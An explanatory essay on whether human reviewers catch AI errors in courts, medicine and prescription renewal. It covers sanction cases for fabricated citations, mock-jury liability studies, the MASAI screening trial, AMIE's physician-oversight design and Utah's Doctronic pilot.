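A party that fails to catch its opponent's AI errors may be denied its legal fees. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that nearly all the quotations in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated (opinion reproduced by APTA, 2025). According to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*, the court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees because that side should have caught the errors itself. The ruling gives lawyers a reason to check each other's work, but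 it also means that when one side saves effort by using AI, both sides may have to check the citations.

### When the error reaches the judge

Judges rely on the two sides to expose each other's mistakes, and this fails when one side doesn't check or is absent. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated a divorce ruling in which the trial judge had sided with a party that seemingly relied on fake cases. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes it as apparently the first known ruling of its kind. The winning party's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order for the judge to sign, which is common in busy courts. A judge who signs such a draft without reading it is like the human in the loop described by Crootof and colleagues who approves everything.

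A similar failure reached the Supreme Court of Georgia in May 2026, in *Payne v. State*. Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as responsible for two fabricated cases and two misdescribed ones. The court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and sent the case back to the trial court. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

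Judges' staff also use AI. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers reported serious errors. Neals's order misquoted court decisions, and Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case. Senator Chuck Grassley released letters from both judges that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help with drafting. Both judges wrote that staff had released a draft before the usual review.

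As at Sullivan & Cromwell, a checking procedure existed, but the opposing lawyers found the errors. Langham's figures include only eight American cases involving judges in 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. The number may be low because judges rarely make these errors or because few of the errors are found. A lawyer who suspects a judge of using AI carelessly has to raise it with that judge, who will also decide the case.

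### Judges and risk scores

Since the 2000s, many American judges have received algorithmic scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its workings secret. He argued that nobody could challenge a score's accuracy without knowing how the software had calculated it.

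The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set conditions on the use of COMPAS scores. A judge may consider a score but may not let it determine the sentence, and must identify other factors that support the decision. Reports containing a score must also include warnings that its method is secret, that it is based on groups and not individuals, and that studies have questioned whether it treats minority defendants fairly. These warnings give judges reasons to be sceptical but not the information needed to find an error in a particular score, so judges lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

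Studies in two other states found that judges often ignored the software, rather than deferring to it as the *Loomis* court had feared. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial, and made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that this only slightly increased releases, and that judges returned towards their old habits over time. Alex Albright later found that Kentucky judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with similar scores, which added to any racial disparity already in the scores.

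Virginia gave judges risk scores when they sentenced people for certain non-violent crimes. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

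Judges departed from the software's advice partly because they were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more. Each of those decisions was an error by the software's standard, but judges have long shown young people mercy because they consider them less to blame. A low adoption rate can therefore mean that reviewers fail to recognise good advice or that they are pursuing an aim the software doesn't account for, whereas a fabricated citation is clearly an error.

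Few experiments have tested real judges with and without AI. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) analyses one from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a risk score and recommendation in randomly chosen cases before deciding on bail. Decisions counted as accurate if the judge required cash bail from people who would otherwise have missed court or committed a new crime, and did not require it from people who would have done neither. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them worse.

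## Who is blamed when a reviewer misses an AI error?

Several people can contribute to an AI system's mistake, from the engineers who built it to the doctor who approved its output. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the blame often falls on the person nearest the failure, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares this person, who takes the blame and so protects the technology, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

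One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot raised the nose when the plane needed it lowered. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots. Certification rules also put the blame on pilots, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot is considered to have failed.

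The argument has three premises:

1. Several people or organisations share control over the outcome.
2. The person nearest the failure lacks the information or power to prevent it.
3. The public or a court blames that person anyway, and pays less attention to the others.

Elish doesn't claim that operators always absorb the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses because its software wrongly indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians repeated the dose. The manufacturer got the blame. Technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects operators to absorb more blame when an accident gets immediate publicity and they could see that something was wrong. The paper is about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and does not cover legal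 liability.

### A radiologist and a lawyer

The first premise is true of most AI-assisted work in medicine and law, but the second is usually false for a lawyer who signs a filing. The lawyer can open every cited case, delete false citations without anyone's permission, and decide whether to file. A judge who fines the lawyer is therefore blaming someone who could have prevented the error. The second premise would be more plausible for a junior lawyer whose firm demanded an overnight check of a long brief and then blamed the junior for missed errors. In the Delaware fee dispute, the court instead sanctioned Richard Rollo, who had delegated the citation check.

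A radiologist often cannot inspect the model but can look at the scan, so if the software misses a visible bleed, the radiologist has independent evidence of the error. But when the software predicts disease from a pattern that people cannot see, the radiologist has little basis for accepting or rejecting the prediction.

An employer can also put a radiologist in this position when the scan is clear. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that asks physicians only to validate an AI's output, then gives them more patients because validation is quick. The physicians start approving almost everything. If a patient sues over an error, the physician may take part of the blame for a workflow that the clinic designed.

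Software companies can use contracts to avoid liability. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case involving a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC (2026) that developers will probably become better able to protect themselves. But Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies bear responsibility for what their systems do.

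### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested whom jurors would blame. According to Nonalgorithmic, 652 adults read a malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. The case had five versions, which differed only in the information about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the figures for the versions in which the AI also missed the bleed.

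| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants learned that half its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

Only the second and third rows describe a reviewer who missed an AI's error. Participants did not blame this radiologist more than one who worked without AI. With about 130 people reading each version, the difference between 50% and 56.3% could easily be due to chance. This is evidence against the third premise, at least for radiologists, although half the participants still sided with the patient.

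Participants blamed the radiologist most for rejecting a correct warning. The software had worked, so this isn't a moral crumple zone. Participants may have had good reason to be harsher, since the AI's flag showed that the bleed was detectable and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. Bernstein suspects they were also overestimating the technology, because people often think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

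The effect of the error rates supports Bernstein's explanation. But a 50% chance of a brain bleed is still a serious warning, so participants who learned the rate may have become too lenient. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in a second case, about a fatal lung cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

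Bernstein's team published a second experiment in March 2026, again about a missed brain bleed that AI had flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. Only 53% blamed one who had also read it before seeing the AI's result, although both missed the bleed.

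### When the doctor follows bad advice

In Bernstein's experiments, the finding was either present or absent. Treatment advice is less clear-cut, and a doctor can harm a patient by following it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge such cases. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer samples. These included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

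Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how reasonable the doctor's decision was. The table regroups the average ratings from 1,202 American adults by the dose the patient received.

| Dose | AI had recommended it | AI had advised against it |
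|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. The 248 German physicians also rated the nonstandard dose as significantly more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but the AI's support made no significant difference for the standard dose. Agreeing with AI might therefore still be an advantage if medical experts replaced the jury.

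Observers seem to consider how much control a reviewer had. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults about a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. On average, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when AI had only organised documents, and at 3.87 when AI had done most of the analysis and the reviewer had mainly checked for obvious procedural errors. This too is evidence against the third premise, though 3.87 is still substantial for such a small role. The participants were all 35 or younger, the scenarios varied several things at once, and the questions covered the AI itself but not the company behind it.

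Companies may escape much of the blame. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who reported that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

### Why agreement may look safer

Suppose software flags a brain bleed and the radiologist is 95% sure it is a false alarm. Among 1,000 such flags, 50 patients would have a bleed. If the radiologist dismissed every flag, all 50 patients sued, and verdicts matched the mock jurors' votes, the radiologist would lose about 36 cases. Without AI, the radiologist would lose 28 cases for the same 50 mistakes. The radiologist could avoid most of these suits by ordering another scan for all 1,000 patients, but 950 of those scans would be unnecessary. Bernstein told Bettelheim that such "defensive medicine" could increase costs and patients' anxiety.

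The experiments suggest that radiologists have a much weaker incentive to look for what the software missed. When the software wrongly finds nothing, a radiologist who agrees with it runs about the same legal risk as one who works without AI. Yet Taib and colleagues found that experienced readers missed many more cancers when the software had also missed them, so extra care could help most in these cases.

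None of these experiments measured whether fear of a lawsuit changes how radiologists read scans. The participants also judged short written cases, whereas a real jury hears rival experts and deliberates. A hospital worried about lawsuits might still have its radiologists read each scan before and after seeing the AI's result. That would take time the software was supposed to save, and it might protect the radiologist more than the patient, since forming an opinion first made little difference in the Milan experiment.

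### Utah's draft and California's veto

Utah's draft law defines a meaningful review and also deals with blame. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state office behind the draft, says on its *Policy Work* page that it wants responsibility to follow the real decision and not fall on "whoever is easiest to name".

Under the draft, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, the law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output had met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could defeat the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or developer, including from claims over how they selected, configured or monitored the system.

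In the earlier example, a doctor receives a sepsis score based on another patient's blood result. If the screen showed only the score, and nothing about the patient made it look wrong, the presumption would probably protect the doctor. The patient could still sue the hospital for configuring the screen that way. If the screen also showed the other patient's name, a jury might decide that a reasonable doctor would have noticed the error.

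The presumption may change few verdicts, because American patients generally have to prove negligence already. It also applies only to clinicians who follow a wrong output, so it would not help the radiologist in Bernstein's experiment, who rejected a correct one. Under the draft, using or not using AI is not in itself a breach of the standard of care. But a jury could still treat a dismissed warning as evidence of carelessness, which gives clinicians another reason to agree with the software.

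When a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, the draft would treat whoever controls the system as a healthcare provider, so patients could sue them for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone with the authority or practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system, which might include a hospital. A patient could recover the full award from any one of those found liable, so a hospital found liable alongside a bankrupt developer could have to pay all of it. This would give hospitals a reason to choose developers carefully.

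The California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026) would have required health facilities to tell staff that they could override software's output when their judgment or the standard of care called for it. The bill would also have protected staff from retaliation. The California Hospital Association objected in its own *AB 2575* that a hospital could not have taken action against a worker who overrode the software "even when a patient is harmed".

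A separate provision of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits by patients. According to Legilist, California already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill would also have barred them from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that ends their own responsibility for the harm. The clinician could still have been liable as well.

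Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that in his veto message he objected to having the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards in retaliation cases. He did not discuss the superseding-cause provision there, so the veto doesn't show whether he opposed it. Developers in California can still try that defence.

### The case for keeping reviewers liable

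The American Medical Association wants laws that protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. It would place responsibility on manufacturers and vendors, and on hospitals or insurers that require the product's use. This would help physicians who could not have found the error, but broad protection could also give physicians less reason to look for detectable errors.

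Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Liability also gives a reviewer a financial reason to check, which exists when:

Cost of checking < chance the output is wrong × chance the check reveals the error × penalty avoided

Suppose 2% of a lawyer's AI-assisted briefs contain a fabricated case, a check always finds it, and the court would otherwise notice it and impose a $5,000 fine. Checking then saves an average of $100 in fines per brief. Without the fine, the lawyer's only reasons to check would be conscience and concern for the client. A doctor who sees only a sepsis score has almost no chance of finding an error by checking, so even a large penalty would not make checking worthwhile. The penalty might instead lead the doctor to order unnecessary tests or avoid the software.

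In Bernstein's second experiment, participants were 22 percentage points less likely to blame the radiologist who had read the scan twice, which suggests that checking can reduce a reviewer's liability. There is weaker evidence that penalties make reviewers more careful. Fabricated-citation cases kept increasing despite fines, though lawyers were also using AI more.

A court can preserve the incentive to check AI output without putting all the blame on the reviewer. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, proposes a way to do this in English law. Doctors there are generally not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts on logical grounds. Berz would keep doctors legally accountable, but would not treat disagreeing with AI as negligent just because the software is more accurate on average. Doctors would have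 a duty to rely on the software only if an institution had endorsed it and they had enough information to judge its output. The court could draw conclusions against a hospital or developer that failed to keep or disclose records that would explain an output.

Utah's draft similarly leaves clinicians liable for errors that a reasonable provider would have caught. A jury would decide which errors those were. In Bernstein's first experiment, participants who learned a single error rate were 24 percentage points less likely to side with the patient.

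## Which designs make human review work better?

Liability can give reviewers a reason to check an AI's output, but they also need time and information. Whether they have these depends on how a hospital or firm organises the work, including which cases people see, when they see the AI's answer and what happens when they disagree with it. The best evidence that these choices matter comes from breast screening. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists who used AI found more cancers while doing 44% less reading.

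### Matching effort to risk

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could allocate this work better. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. If the software failed, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

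The radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were told to finish reading each mammogram before turning on the software's marks on suspicious areas. For roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Their main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The table combines these results with the earlier ones and with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

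| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced these cancers. The interval does exclude an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

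The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. The radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening would have found. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not rise.

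The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, or about 255 of 655, so they were not just approving the software's choices. Recalling the whole group would have added 400 recalls to the total of 1,110, though a few of those 400 women may have had cancer.

MASAI addresses the problem of people spending most of their attention on healthy cases. Unlike in autonomous use of DERM, the skin cancer software, a radiologist still reads every scan, but may look less carefully at those they know have low scores. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to have some influence, so that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But radiologists may also miss cancers that the software scored low, as the experienced readers did in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study.

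The main cost is the software, and the researchers have not yet reported whether the saved reading time pays for it. The trial used only one AI product, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' experience in screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar gain in a study of 463,094 women in Germany, where radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women. That study did not assign women at random, so it is weaker evidence that AI caused the difference.

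### Separating the interview from the advice

A doctor can also leave the gathering of information to AI and keep control of what the patient is told. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that interviews patients and works out possible diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a "guardrailed" version that may not give the patient individual medical advice. It works in three steps:

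1. AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms and history by text. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation.
2. AMIE writes a structured medical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript in an interface called the clinician cockpit. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

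AMIE's design reduces the time a doctor must be available. With Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. AMIE's physician can review the whole case later, and the patient receives no advice until then. If the physician had enough time for each case, the review would probably count as meaningful under Utah's draft law.

To test the design, actors played each of 60 patients three times, speaking once to AMIE, once to an early-career physician, and once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them.

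| Measure | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Important warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

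Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. But the comparison with human interviewers probably favors AMIE, because the clinicians had no training in this unusual task and physicians in particular are used to giving advice as they go. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, say the study likely underestimates what clinicians can do.

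The physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13, so the good results came mostly from AMIE's interviews and notes. Physicians did better at removing details AMIE had invented, which they could find by comparing the note with the transcript. They had no similar way to check a diagnosis. Some edits may also have served purposes the raters did not share, such as making a note suitable for billing.

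The reviewing physicians found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long. They also wanted to question the patient directly, which the interface did not allow. A hospital could add that feature fairly cheaply. Results with actors are also weak evidence of how the design would affect real patients. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger test, after a first study at one hospital in which a safety supervisor could interrupt the AI.

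### An independent first judgment

Many proposals ask reviewers to record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, so that the answer can't influence it. On its own, this step has achieved little. In the Milan experiment, it barely reduced how often radiologists followed wrong AI ratings, and in Everett's trial, it did not improve physicians' overall scores.

In both experiments, the reviewer could replace the first opinion after seeing the AI's. A hospital can instead keep both opinions and have someone settle the disagreement. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, every mammogram flagged by a radiologist or the AI was discussed, so neither one's reading alone could cancel the other's warning. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists first read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results.

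This method found more cancers than two radiologists did without AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the same study, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers found by an estimated 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from no difference to 9% more.

In MASAI, radiologists found 29% more cancers even though they saw the risk scores from the start. Hernström and colleagues think having the AI's information may be one reason for the larger gain, and the different software may be another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against combining the two trials' results because the trials addressed different questions. Still, the results don't support the idea that radiologists find the most cancers when the AI's answer is hidden.

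When the reader forms a first opinion separately from the AI, the hospital can also record both answers and later count how often one was right and the other wrong. These figures are needed to calculate whether review adds accuracy, as with CORA. If the reader sees the AI's answer first, nobody can tell what the reader would have found alone.

This design requires a complete human judgment on every case. A screening programme that already pays for two readings can afford that, since AI can replace one of them. The design makes much less sense for a lawyer using AI to research a brief, who would have to do all the research first. For radiologists, the mock-jury experiment suggests that legal protection may partly make up for the extra work.

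### Slowing prompts, planted errors and referral

A slowing prompt interrupts a reviewer who might otherwise approve something too quickly, for example by showing a warning or asking for a reason before the reviewer can continue. These prompts are easy to add, and in the follow-up to Qazi's trial they raised trained physicians' scores on written cases. But a busy clinician who sees the same warning all day may learn to dismiss it. Clinical officers in Kenya could not skip AI Consult's red alerts, yet they fully followed only a fifth of them.

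Prompts also take time. One that adds 15 seconds to each of 200 daily cases takes 50 minutes a day. A hospital could show the prompt only where a mistake would be serious or the AI is often wrong, which would save time and make the prompt more informative. But many hospitals don't collect the information they would need to know where the AI is often wrong.

Organizations can plant errors to measure whether reviewers are paying attention. For decades, airport security software has added images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags, then told screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could add a few mammograms with known cancers and falsely reassuring AI scores to a radiologist's list, and a law firm could cite an invented case in a draft brief.

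Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 scans a year and the hospital adds 50 scans with planted errors, which increases the workload by only 0.5%. If the radiologist catches 40 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. That estimate is precise enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, but not to rank two careful ones. Without planted errors, the hospital might wait years to learn what a reviewer had missed.

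Planted errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes, or the test will measure the wrong skill. A hospital must remove every planted case before it can affect a patient, and a law firm must do the same before filing. If managers punish missed errors without counting the good AI answers that reviewers reject, reviewers will start rejecting too much. Recent medical experiments show that planted errors can reveal how often people follow bad advice, but the studies were short, so they are not evidence that regular planting keeps reviewers alert.

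Referral leaves clear cases to the software and sends uncertain ones to a person. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot in India that answers questions from community health workers who have only a few weeks' training. It saves scarce expertise by passing only the questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

Referring cases to a person when the AI is uncertain differs from MASAI's use of risk scores, because an AI can be confident about a high score or uncertain about a low one. Under referral, as in Rajpurkar's plan for chest X-rays, nobody reviews answers that are confident but wrong. Reviewers can't discover these errors from the cases referred to them, so someone has to check a random sample of the rest.

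### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic combines referral with a gradual withdrawal of human review. A patient chooses a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, from about 190 options, answers an AI's questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI may renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and Doctronic also excluded injected drugs.

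Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah is meant to spare doctors routine work and help patients who run out of medicine because a renewal is slow or expensive. A physician must authorise each of the first 250 requests in each group of drugs. Accounts differ on what happens next. Nonalgorithmic reports that physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone out, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% check as the second phase and random sampling as the third.

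The state's contract adds safeguards beyond the review of individual cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to tell patients they are dealing with AI and to report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI. The company must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

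Doctronic published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| AI's recommendation | Requests | What physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first physician agreed with 655 and wanted more information on 65 |
| Do not renew | 280 | Physicians agreed with 193 and considered 87 overly cautious |

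A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information. At least one physician agreed with the AI on 97% of its recommended renewals, a figure Doctronic has publicised. This measure is generous because the second review could only raise it. If a second physician had also checked the 655 renewals that the first approved, they might have objected to some of them. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since begun an independent review.

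The later figures are less encouraging. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. In 13 of the reviewed cases, two physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. That is about one in 180 if physicians reviewed every request, and a higher rate if they reviewed fewer. At one in 180, 1,000 unreviewed renewals would include about six such cases, and a random check of 10% of those renewals would have slightly less than an even chance of including any.

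Doctronic also reports no adverse events, but 600 renewals without one would still be consistent with a true rate as high as one in 200. If a physician authorised each renewal, the record is also weak evidence of how safely the AI would act alone. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. It also disclosed that outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, though it considered harm to typical users unlikely.

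In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. State officials declined, noting in their *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This addresses the board's concern for the first phase but not for the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot.

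Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. Jaiswal and colleagues point out in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents do not show that the AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They conclude, in a sentence quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "[r]ules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Missing data is the main weakness of referral. A patient who doesn't know that their latest blood test was abnormal looks like a simple case to the AI. Physicians who review the same answers without the test result would miss the problem too, so a high agreement rate would not reveal it.

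Utah's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' records and compares the pilot with ordinary renewals, many of which rely on limited information. The comparison is fair because a doctor who renews a prescription in seconds may not open the record either, although the doctor can open it when something seems odd.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it wrongly refuses. That change would also alter which errors get through. Agreement rates measured before the change would be weak evidence for reducing review after it, unless physicians first checked a new set of cases.

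### Making the institution prove that review works

All these designs can fail in a hospital that adopts them without testing them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The policies may then do harm, because they make a faulty tool look safe enough to use. Green would put the burden on the institution, in two stages:

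1. Before it adopts a tool, a government agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and must show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works.
2. The public must be able to review this justification, and the agency can go ahead only with democratic approval.

Under such a rule, Michigan's unemployment agency could not have defended its fraud software just by saying that investigators handled some of the cases. It would have had to test how many false accusations the investigators caught, and to justify averaging wages over a quarter.

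Green wrote about governments. The first stage of his proposal could easily be applied in a private hospital or law firm, but the second would need a substitute such as a regulator or a patients' panel. Another drawback is that the proposal requires proof for the new system but not for the old one, and existing human decisions may be slow, biased or unavailable. A fair test would therefore compare the proposed combination of person and AI with what people receive now.

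Evidence from before adoption also goes out of date as the software, the patients and the staff change. Price told Michigan Law that hospitals should therefore monitor "the combination of human and AI" over time. Monitoring only the AI would not reveal that a reviewer had stopped checking its answers. Tracking how often reviewers reject those answers is not enough either, because the rate could fall if the AI improved or if the reviewers gave up. Hospitals can find out which happened by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, or by tracking patients' outcomes.

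The objection that a small hospital or a two-person law firm can't afford any of these measures is right about testing. At MASAI's rates, a small clinic that screened 2,000 women a year would have about 16 whose cancer was found at screening or before the next one. With so few cases, the clinic's estimate of its own sensitivity would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, too much to tell a good year from a bad one, even if the clinic had plenty of money.

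If fifty such clinics pooled their results, they would have about 800 cancers a year and could estimate their average sensitivity to within about three points. Price likewise wants policymakers, academic medical centres and non-governmental organisations to develop shared standards, so that good design isn't limited to the richest hospitals. Bar associations could similarly test legal research tools and publish the tools' error rates. Regulators could make vendors pay for much of the work, since a vendor can spread the cost over all its customers.

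Pooling can't replace every local check. Fifty clinics with good average results may include one whose scanner produces images the software misreads, or whose only radiologist approves everything. That clinic still needs a few planted errors, a record of disagreements, and someone with the authority to switch the tool off. The time AI saves may be enough for this work. In MASAI, AI saved about 1,800 readings for every 2,000 women, or 30 hours of work if a reading takes a minute. A clinic that had only one reader per scan before AI would save nothing this way and would need outside money for the checks.

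## How are AI findings reviewed in security auditing today?

A security audit is a systematic search of software or an organisation's systems for weaknesses that an attacker could use. AI tools now find suspected flaws much faster than people can check and fix them. Experts still review many of the most serious findings, but thousands of others go straight to the people who maintain the software.

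### The steps of an audit

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to audit its online appointment system. The table shows the steps and how the work is divided between people and AI, according to AI companies' descriptions of their own tools.

| Step | What it involves | What AI can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | Choosing what to examine | Map the code and suggest where to look first | Which systems to include |
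| Finding flaws | Searching for suspected weaknesses | Most of the search | Little, once the search starts |
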